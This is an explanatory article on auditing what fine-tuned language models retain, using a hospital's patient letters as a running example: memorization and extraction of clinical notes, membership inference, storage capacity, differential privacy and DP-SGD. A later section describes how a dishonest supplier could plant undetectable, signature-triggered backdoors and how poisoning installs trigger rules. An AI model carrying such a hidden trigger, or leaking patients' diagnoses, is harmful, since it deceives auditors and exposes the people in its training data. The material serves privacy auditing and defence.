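# Auditing what fine-tuned and long-context language models retain

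## Where a language model keeps information, and what an audit asks

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it to fit a large body of writing, and some of that writing leaves traces specific enough to recover. Auditing a model for what it retains means gathering evidence about whether such traces exist, what they concern, and who could access them.

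A hospital might fine-tune a model on its patient letters so that doctors can draft new ones faster. If a former patient then asks whether the model still holds the diagnosis in one of those letters, the hospital has no way to look it up in the model as it can in its records system, where a search by name takes seconds.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model with downloadable weights, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices. They then gave it roughly what an appointment reminder contains (name, date of birth, date of the last visit, provider, practice location), with no medical information, and had it write a clinical note. In 95.9% of the notes it produced, at least one stretch of 30 tokens (about twenty words) exactly matched that patient's real notes. This figure should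 be discounted somewhat because over a third of the matching text was template wording, such as lists of normal findings, and the researchers had deliberately picked patients with sensitive diagnoses and left their names in.

### The places where text leaves a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "once upon a", a model whose training data included fairy tales will give "time" a high probability (an example from Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer*, 2024). A sampling step then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again.

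Multiplying these token probabilities gives the generation probability, the chance that the model produces one exact sequence after a given prompt. For a prompt p and a continuation of n tokens:

P(y₁…yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.9, the model produces the whole passage about once in 194 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it does so about 60% of the time. Long passages with a high generation probability are therefore rare and need an explanation.

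Pretraining sets the weights, the numbers that determine the model's probabilities. An algorithm goes through an enormous general collection of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, specialized collection, here the letters. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which contains about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can train two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total, and the model adds their product to the original matrix. If the hospital keeps the add-on in a separate file, deleting that file removes everything the model learned from the letters, including the useful parts.

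A small adapter added to the model can still store a patient's diagnosis. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapter methods of this kind reduce memorization, not that they prevent it. Training the model only to predict the doctor's reply, with the patient's details used only as input, doesn't rule out a leak either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines this case, in which personal data appear in the training inputs but never in the targets, and treats it as a leak in its own right.

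Other stores hold information without any training. The context window is the text a model can take into account at once: the prompt, any attached documents and the output so far. The model represents each token at each layer by a list of numbers, the hidden state. From each hidden state it computes two more lists, the key and the value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The serving software stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. If the hospital wants doctors to be able to find similar old letters, its software computes an embedding for each letter and puts it in a database.

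| Store | How long it lasts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | As long as any copy of the file exists | Whoever hosts the model; everyone, if the developer publishes the weights |
| LoRA add-on | Until someone deletes the file; merging it into the weights makes it part of them | The hospital, or the company that runs the fine-tuning |
| Embeddings | Until someone deletes the database entry | The operator of the database |
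| Context window | One request or conversation; longer where the service keeps logs | The user and the provider |
| KV cache | Usually seconds to hours, depending on the provider's settings | Whoever runs the server |
| Hidden states | Normally only during the computation, unless someone records them | Whoever runs the server |

Deleting the letter from the records system changes none of these stores. The hospital has to check each one separately, and the weights are the hardest to check.

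### Why the hospital cannot simply look, or ask

A text search of the weight file for the patient's name finds nothing. A search for "diabetes" might find an entry in the vocabulary list that comes with the model, but that entry would be there whether or not any patient had diabetes. Storing information as numbers doesn't by itself make it hard to recover. No one can see a JPEG image by reading its numbers either, but as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, a standard procedure turns every JPEG back into its image without further information from the user. A file system also keeps each image in its own place and indexes those places.

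Training a language model on a single document can change all of its weights, and each weight also affects how the model handles many other texts. What the model retains from the document therefore overlaps with what it retains from the rest of its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that, in general, memorized text has no location that an index could point to, and no query can list what a model has memorized or the prompts that would make it produce that text. Researchers have had partial success finding memorized text in the weights, but they start with a passage they already suspect the model has memorized.

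Asking the model is easier but provides little evidence of what it retains. Its reply to "Do you remember this patient?" is just a continuation of the prompt. "No" may come from chat training to decline such questions, and "yes, asthma" may be a plausible guess. Experiments on other kinds of self-knowledge give no reason to trust such replies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models from six laboratories predict their own behavior, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Across nine evaluations, the predictions correlated with the measured behavior at only +0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28, so the models' answers drew on a general picture of AI systems. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge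 of Language* (2025) reports a similar result for grammar and word prediction, finding that a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than expected from the general similarity between models.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) offers a counterexample, though for a different kind of question. It describes a method that got fine-tuned models to give correct general descriptions of what they had picked up, such as "I tend to say things that are not true". None of these experiments tested recall of a training record, so they bear on the hospital's problem only by analogy. A self-report may suggest where to look, but it cannot replace a test.

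### What the audit is looking for

The patient wants to know about a specific record, just as a publisher may want to know whether a model can reproduce a passage, such as a page of a novel.

The hospital might also worry that an outside company used its whole archive of letters without permission. An auditor could show this and still be unable to say whether the company used this patient's letter. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted known documents into one stage of a model's training and found that they could rarely identify an individual document from a single exposure. But small shifts add up across documents, and with 13 pairs, each with one document used in training and a similar one held out, their test had an 80% chance of detecting that training had included the collection, at a 5% risk of false alarm.

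An audit may also look for a behavior or trait that fine-tuning taught. Suppose the letters came from a department that habitually played down side effects, and the model now does so for every drug. The training data may never state this habit, and reading the data may not reveal how widely the model applies it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* includes a model that learned to write Danzig for Gdańsk and then began to add German nationalist history unprompted. Auditors often do not know in advance which behavior to search for, whereas they can find a diagnosis by looking for particular words.

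### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorized a piece of training data if someone could, by any means, reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction occurs when a user intentionally prompts the model to produce such a copy and succeeds. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it.

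Suppose a doctor at the hospital uses the model to draft a letter for one patient, and the model outputs a paragraph from another patient's letter. This is regurgitation. If a relative types in a name and date of birth to obtain that paragraph and succeeds, this is extraction, or deliberate regurgitation. Both depend on memorization, which happens during training, whether or not anyone ever prompts the model. A filter that blocks patient names in the chat window makes extraction harder but doesn't remove the memorized text from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which keeps scans of complete books but permanently withholds some pages from public view.

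These definitions suit copyright better than they suit the patient's privacy. A diagnosis can be one word, hardly a substantial portion of a letter, and a model can disclose it in a paraphrase that copies nothing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) treats a specific training sequence as memorized when the model gives it an unusually high probability, which indicates that the model's weights encode information about that sequence. This definition covers the novel and extends naturally to a single word in a letter. It also allows for memorized text that no prompt reliably brings out. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) likewise separates memorization in the model from extraction in its outputs.

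### Measuring it

An auditor's access determines what they can measure. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's outputs, which are text and, on some services, token probabilities. Ronaghi and colleagues needed only this level of access for their attack. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, such as hidden states. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has white-box access, while one that fine-tunes through a vendor's interface may have little more access than the doctors who use the model.

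Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, built a test very close to the patient's question. They took published clinical cases, attached an invented patient identifier such as ZYRA-4927 to each, and fine-tuned models to name the diagnosis. They then tested the models with the identifier alone. Since each identifier occurs in exactly one training example, a model can do better than guessing only if it has stored which patient has which diagnosis. The score is the probability the model assigns to the correct diagnosis.

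A score becomes a test once the auditor sets a threshold. Suppose the hospital scores 1,000 patients whose letters were used in training and 1,000 whose letters were not, and 300 of the first group and 10 of the second score above the threshold. The true-positive rate is 30% and the false-positive rate is 1%. At these rates, a positive result is stronger evidence about one person when a larger share of the people tested were in the training data. If an outsider runs the same test on 10,000 people, of whom only 100 were in the letters, it correctly flags 30 of those 100 and wrongly flags 99 others, so a flagged person has a 23% chance of having been in the training data.

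AUC, the area under the curve that plots true-positive against false-positive rates, summarizes a score without fixing a threshold:

AUC = P(score of a random training item > score of a random non-training item)

An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Because AUC is an average, it can hide the people most at risk. A test that identifies 5% of patients with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only 0.525. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a real example, an audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues, in which the attack barely beat chance overall, although membership could be inferred almost perfectly for some patients.

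AUC can also overstate how well a test detects training data. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a document was in its training data, and it relies on the expectation that a model predicts familiar text more easily. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes how the evaluation goes wrong when an evaluator assembles the groups of training and non-training documents after the fact. If the training documents are older or differ in style, a test can score well by detecting the date or style rather than membership.

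### Had the model not seen it

All these measures depend on what the model would do if it had not seen the text. In an example from Stanford AI Lab researchers, Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, continues a list of laboratory abbreviations with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and several further terms, word for word as in a passage that occurs once in its training data. The researchers found that a copy of the model saved before training reached that passage produced the same words. General familiarity with medical abbreviations was therefore enough to produce them, without memorizing the passage from a single exposure. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) makes the same point.

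A model can guess a diagnosis more easily than a list of enzymes. If a prompt mentions metformin, for example, the model will suggest diabetes even for a patient who was not in its training data. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore removed telltale medications from their prompts and ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not used in training. Their AUC measures how well the generated notes separate patients with a diagnosis from those without it. When the prompt included the appointment details, the AUC for trained-on patients was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For the comparison patients it was lower by 0.29 and 0.32, which puts HIV at about chance. When the prompt held only public facts such as age and occupation, the average AUC was near chance for trained-on patients, and training made no difference. The leak of HIV status was thus almost entirely due to training, while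 a small part of the abortion result came from inference that a model could make without training on those patients' notes.

The most direct answer would come from a counterfactual model, the same model trained without the letter. (Differential privacy, which is applied during training, guarantees that the two models would differ only slightly.) Repeating a pretraining run for each document is impractical, so in the studies that Xiong and colleagues describe, researchers train a few models and leave a whole group of documents out of each. The hospital can probably repeat a fine-tuning run without one patient's letters, but it would need several runs with the letters and several without to distinguish their effect from random variation in training.

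Comparing the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning takes less compute, but it overstates memorization, because the fine-tuned model will also have learned how the hospital words its letters. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the records in half at random and training one model on each half. Comparing these two models cancels out what both learned, so if one still does better at predicting a patient's diagnosis, that suggests it learned the diagnosis from that patient's record.

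A well-controlled test can support the claim that the model holds this diagnosis, but it is harder to establish that the model does not. Cooper and colleagues stress that failure to extract a sequence is no evidence that it was absent from the training data, since the model may encode it in a way that the chosen prompts do not bring out. After a negative result, the hospital can report which prompts it tried, what access it had, and how often its test would have caught a diagnosis known to be there. If the test does find the diagnosis, the patient may well ask for its removal. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used, which makes the counterfactual model the standard for judging the removal.

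## Formal limits: capacity, privacy guarantees and undetectable behavior

An auditor can test only some of the prompts a model might receive, but a mathematical result can cover all of them. Some results set upper bounds on how much a model can store, or on how much any test can reveal about one record. Another shows that a dishonest trainer can plant behavior that no efficient test will find. All of these results depend on assumptions, and the auditor first has to check whether those assumptions fit the model in question.

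### How much a model can store

An encoder that uses a language model's predictions can compress a text x to about −log₂ P(x) bits, where P(x) is the probability the model assigns to the text. A text with probability 1 in 1,024 therefore takes about 10 bits. If a patient letter compresses better after training, the model has gained information, but perhaps only about how doctors write.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed this ambiguity by training models on strings of random tokens. One random string doesn't help to predict another, so the model has nothing general to learn and can compress the training strings only by storing information about them. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method with strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and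 each string carries 704. A model that compresses a training string to 200 bits has memorized 504 bits of it. The researchers add up the memorized bits over all the strings and repeat the training with larger sets until the total stops rising, at which point it equals the model's capacity.

Morris and colleagues' GPT-style models levelled off at 3.5 to 4 bits per parameter (trained weight). A later version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives about 3.6. The measured value depends on the setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits from experiments with synthetic facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-data method and got about 0.8. Longer training also raises the result. Tan and colleagues' figure rose from 3.04 to 3.95 when they trained a small model for 16 times as many steps. The only certain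 ceiling is the number of bits used to store each weight, often 16.

Llama 3 8B cannot contain a copy of everything it was trained on. It has 8 billion parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so that capacity averages one bit for every 520 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

But a model need not spread its capacity evenly. Even without compression, a novel of 130,000 tokens takes 2.2 million bits, less than 0.01% of the model's total capacity, at 17 bits per token (enough to pick any entry from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000). Identifying one diagnosis among a thousand takes 10 bits. In an appendix, Morris and colleagues describe a model that recited an entire, unusually rare training sequence from a single token. They also fitted a formula for how membership inference weakens as the training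 set outgrows the model's capacity. The formula predicts that membership inference fails on the average document in a modern pretraining set, but this doesn't establish whether it fails on unusual documents.

Capacity limits do not rule out that the hospital's fine-tuned model stored every patient's diagnoses. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA add-ons store 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At equal size, add-ons on the layers that process each token separately held about 1.5 times as much as add-ons on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. By their estimate, a typical add-on for a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 10 megabytes. Divided among the roughly 27,000 patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' archive, that averages about 3,000 bits each, enough to store every diagnosis many times over.

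### Whether a model can learn without memorizing

Capacity limits how much a model can store, but Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) prove in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that some learning problems require an accurate model to store a good deal. In their basic problem, a learner sees n examples from one cluster, each a list of d numbers, and must then distinguish new members of the cluster from background noise. A loose analogy is a rare disease that appears in only a handful of letters. Any learner that does this with reasonable accuracy must retain on the order of d/n bits about its training examples, beyond what describes the cluster itself.

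To recognize a new member of such a cluster, the model must contain some information about it, which can only have come from the training examples. Two members share very little, so only a small fraction of the model's information about the training examples helps with the new one. The model therefore has to retain a lot of unhelpful information to have enough that helps. With more examples it needs to retain less, and simple algorithms come close to this minimum. The argument extends to language models by analogy, since they too must predict well in contexts that occurred once or twice in training.

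Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, studied the same question experimentally by training 18 open models on artificial languages with known grammars. They counted a string as memorized once the model predicted it better than a counterfactual model trained without that string ever did. By the time each model predicted new strings most accurately, it had already memorized nearly all the training strings of a language with little regularity, and a sizable share in a more regular one. Models memorize different strings at different times, and no single stopping point avoids all memorization.

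A simpler measure, which counts a string as memorized if the model predicts it well enough, gave the opposite result, with no memorization in the irregular language and almost total memorization in the regular one. An auditor who uses one fixed cut-off for all text can therefore flag boilerplate and miss an unpredictable detail, such as a diagnosis.

Ghosh and colleagues use the word "unavoidable" without a theorem to support it. They trained their models on small datasets for many passes, and to save computation they usually estimated the counterfactual from unseen strings of similar frequency. A string can also pass their test when the model predicts it only slightly better than it otherwise would. The hospital should expect some trace of its letters in any well-trained model, but an auditor who detects a trace still has to show that someone could recover a diagnosis from it.

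### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the trace that one record can leave. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models, some more probable than others. Let D be the hospital's letters and D′ the same letters without one of them. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible trained models:

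P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Apart from the small allowance δ, no outcome becomes more than e^ε times as likely because of one letter.

This limits every membership test. Let S be the models for which a test answers "the letter was in the data". Its probability under D is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and under D′ the false-positive rate (FPR). Applying the definition to the answers "in" and "not in" gives two inequalities:

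TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that limits of this kind on false alarms and missed detections are equivalent to the definition. They hold even for an attacker who has the weights, unlimited computing power and every other letter in the archive. With δ set to zero and a false-positive rate of 1%, they give:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
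|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 5, the first inequality gives a limit of 148%, which has no effect because it is above 100%, so the 99.3% comes from the second. Suppose again that an outsider tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the letters. The chance that a flagged person was in the letters is at most 7% at ε = 2 and about 50% at ε = 5.

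The standard way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced. Ordinary training computes a gradient, the change in the weights that would best improve the predictions, for a batch of examples at a time. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g separately for each example in the batch.
2. Clip it to a maximum length C, replacing g with g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
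3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
4. Update the weights and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, which yields the final ε and δ.

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a letter whose odd content produces a gradient of length 20 can influence the sum no more than any other letter can. The noise then hides whether that letter contributed. Gradients must be clipped before they are summed, because the total doesn't show how much came from each letter. Clipping each letter's gradient separately slows training because common software doesn't readily provide gradients for single examples, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains.

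A model can show little leakage and still have a weak privacy guarantee. Suppose the hospital trains with ε = 8 and finds that the best attacks it knows do no better than chance. The guarantee in the table still allows an attack that succeeds almost every time. Epsilon limits leakage for the most exposed record that could have been in the data, against an attacker who knows all the other records. The usual accounting also assumes that this attacker sees every update during training. Real attackers know less, and most records are less exposed. The hospital's test gives a lower bound on leakage and ε gives an upper bound, and at ε = 8 the gap between them covers almost the whole possible range.

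The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Ronaghi and colleagues' archive held an average of 14 notes per patient. If the hospital protects single notes at ε = 1, the general rule for groups of records gives a patient with 14 notes a guarantee of ε = 14, which is useless. The hospital therefore needs to clip gradients and account for privacy loss per patient. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover guesses that the model could make without that patient's notes.

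*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD, the largest open-weight model trained this way at the time. It used the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as Gemma 2. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each update combined about 518,000 sequences and added noise of 0.61 times the clipping length. In any direction, the noise was therefore comparable to the most that one sequence could contribute, but much smaller than the combined contribution of thousands of sequences that shared a pattern.

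Google tested VaultGemma for memorization by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its continuation with the next 50. It found no match, even when it allowed for 10% edits, whereas all the Gemma models without differential privacy had reproduced some text. Differential privacy also made the model less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 1B. Feldman and colleagues' result suggests that losses on rare facts should be expected, but VaultGemma also scored lower on every other test reported.

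Google's guarantee doesn't cover a whole document or person. The sampling could include one document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the group privacy rule gives ε = 14. The guarantee also doesn't extend to later training, so if the hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on its letters in the ordinary way, those letters have no protection.

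An auditor cannot determine ε from the finished weights, because it is a property of the training procedure. The auditor needs the code, the training records, and reason to believe that the trainer ran that code. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to make differentially private training verifiable.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

The hospital may hire an outside company to do the fine-tuning. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out what a dishonest company could hide in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "approve" or "refuse" for loan applications. A backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by altering the input slightly. It is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly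 trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in these cases:

| Auditor's access | Assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | One-way functions exist | Classifiers from any training procedure |
| White-box, plus the training data | Certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and random first-layer weights |
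| White-box, plus the training data | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network is hard | Similar networks with ReLU units, a common simple type |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography needs such functions to exist, and much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems being hard to solve. Nobody has proved either assumption.

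Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it behaves identically but gradient descent no longer changes it. An auditor with the weights would at least notice that training had no effect.

The black-box result is the easiest to extend to language models, because a language model is also a classifier whose categories are the possible next tokens. A company that controls the network can add a hidden check that overrides the model's output when the input carries a valid digital signature. Finding an input that triggers the check without the signing key would require forging a signature. Prompting therefore cannot rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier.

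The theorem applies much more narrowly with white-box access, because its proof needs a first layer that stays random, whereas gradient descent adjusts all of a large language model's many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept. Later work covers some language models through indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so thoroughly that its code reveals little, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes those constructions as far from practical.

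How the backdoor gets into the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only label training examples according to a secret trigger rule. If training on those labels teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples could learn it by the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

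Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's models recognized new triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85–93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both scored about 50%, or chance. The attacker's models still scored 82–87% on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorized individual triggers without learning the rule.

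This is of limited use to an auditor. Kaneko's defender starts with a representative set of inputs already labeled as triggers or harmless, which an auditor usually lacks, and the result concerns working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. If the hospital fine-tunes the model itself, on its own letters and with its own code, it blocks the routes that the cryptographic constructions need, except for anything already in the model it downloaded. A habit of playing down side effects differs from these constructions because it needs no secret key and shows up whenever someone asks about a drug.

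## Inserting known documents into training to see what one exposure leaves

Researchers can learn little from mathematical limits about how strong a trace one document leaves in an ordinary training run. To measure that trace, they need documents the model certainly trained on (members) and comparable documents it certainly did not (non-members). Early benchmarks for membership inference mostly lacked comparable non-members, so they made attacks look much more effective than they were.

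### Benchmarks that need no model

WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that never query a language model. One, which only checks whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023, detected 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate. Another, which counts words, detected 94.7%. The best published attack, which used the model, had detected 43.2%. Blind classifiers also outperformed published attacks on the other seven benchmarks in the study. Even a one-month gap leaves clues. For example, arXiv papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4" as papers from February.

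An attack could still have detected real membership on such a benchmark. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text held out of Pythia's training. Min-K%, an attack that averages the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, separated these replacements from the newer articles with an AUC of 0.7, about the same as for the real members. When training text and held-out text came from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) likewise found that attacks barely beat guessing on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and traced apparent successes to differences in date.

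Removing duplicates can also make the training and held-out sets differ. If both copies of a rare document land in the training set, deduplication removes one, but if both land in the held-out set and the evaluator compares that set only with the training data, both stay. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing text from just before a saved checkpoint with text from just after it. Because developers shuffle the data, both come from the same distribution, but only the earlier text has affected the checkpoint. On Pythia models tested this way, blind classifiers and all six attacks scored AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51.

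In some models, attacks still find a modest signal when members and non-members are better matched. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68 on the OLMo 2 models, although the more effective attacks reached about 0.9 on two sets of school math problems. Without the matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, and some fell. On the same collection of math web pages, one attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31.

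A score near 0.5 on a clean benchmark is still ambiguous, since either training left no trace or the attack missed it.

### A twin of an official training run

Banaei and colleagues could tell these apart because they had something close to a counterfactual model. They worked with OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. After pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, this model goes through mid-training, a further 50 billion tokens during which the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) falls to zero. The researchers repeated mid-training with some of the text replaced:

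1. They collected documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For the main test they searched all of OLMo's pretraining and mid-training data and removed documents that shared a passage of 40 words or more with it.
2. They formed 7,814 pairs from the same source, matched by length and by how well the model predicted them before mid-training.
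3. A coin flip decided which document of each pair to insert and which to hold out.
4. Starting from AI2's checkpoint, they trained on AI2's data in AI2's order, except that the inserted documents took over 0.2% of the positions.
5. They scored every document under their own model and under AI2's, which had gone through the same stage without the insertions.

AI2's model is the twin. A document's gain is the difference between its average log-probability per token under the two models:

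gain(d) = L_new(d) − L_twin(d)

The effect of training on a document is its gain minus the gain of its held-out partner. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042 on average, although neither model had trained on them, because the new model had trained on many other arXiv papers. Inserting an arXiv paper into training increased its gain by only another 0.023. An auditor who compared the two models on the suspect paper alone would mostly measure what the new model had learned about arXiv papers in general.

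The main test used 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Insertion raised the log probability of each token by 0.0221 on average, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. Over 1,000 tokens, this compounds to make the document e^22.1, or about 4 billion, times as probable, though it remains extremely improbable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, which shows that a single exposure leaves a trace.

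### Deciding about one document

The trace is rarely enough to identify the document. The effect varies so much between documents that its standard deviation, 0.031, exceeds its average. With the twin as reference, the test had an AUC of 0.767 but detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

If 1% of the documents that an auditor screens were in the training data, the chance that a flagged document is one of them is:

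P(member | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.038) / (0.01 × 0.038 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.037

A positive result is right about 4% of the time. If half the documents were in the training data, it would be right 79% of the time, so the credibility of an accusation based on this test depends mainly on what the auditor had reason to believe before running it.

Averages over short documents are noisier, so the researchers divided each document's score by an estimate of its noise, which raised the detection rate to 8.8%. They also set a separate threshold for each group of documents, because the high-scoring held-out arXiv papers had determined the single threshold used for every group. Separate thresholds alone gave a detection rate of 16.5%, and both changes together gave 31.4%. With both, a positive result in the example above would be right about 24% of the time. Most of the improvement came from short texts.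 With separate thresholds but no noise adjustment, the test detected 52% of StackExchange posts but 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers added these analyses after fixing their original plan, and some thresholds are based on a handful of held-out documents.

No outside auditor has the twin. The table shows the plain score with weaker references, and the number of matched pairs needed to detect that training included a whole collection:

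| Reference model | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Pairs for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% | – |
| Published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Same recipe and data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

A reference model trained on the same data as the twin, but in a different order, is nearly as good as the twin. Random variation between training runs is therefore not the main obstacle. However, the reference used exactly the twin's data mixture, so an auditor would need the developer's data to train one like it.

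### Deciding about a collection

Averaging over n pairs shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, while the average effect stays the same. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the number of pairs is roughly:

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

Here d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation. With the twin, d is 0.71 and n is 12.3, which rounds up to 13 pairs. With the published checkpoint, d drops to about 0.27.

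Adding more documents does not fix a comparison between mismatched sources. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly reported training on the papers in more than 99.9% of trials. The two sources differ systematically, so averaging over more documents makes the difference clearer.

A real claimant needs comparison documents, and Maini and colleagues proposed that authors use their unpublished drafts. Their method computes many membership scores for the published and unpublished texts, uses half of the texts to learn which scores are informative, and runs a statistical test on the other half. It distinguished training from held-out text in every part of Pythia's training data that they tried, with no false positives, but those two sets came from a random split. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with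 Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that differences in topic between blog posts were enough to produce false positives, and proposes having a language model write the comparison texts. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested that remedy on collections the size of a typical AI benchmark, where it gave the right answer in 12 of 32 cases. The classifier had mostly learned to tell real text from synthetic text, a problem that largely disappeared when the text generator had far more data to learn from.

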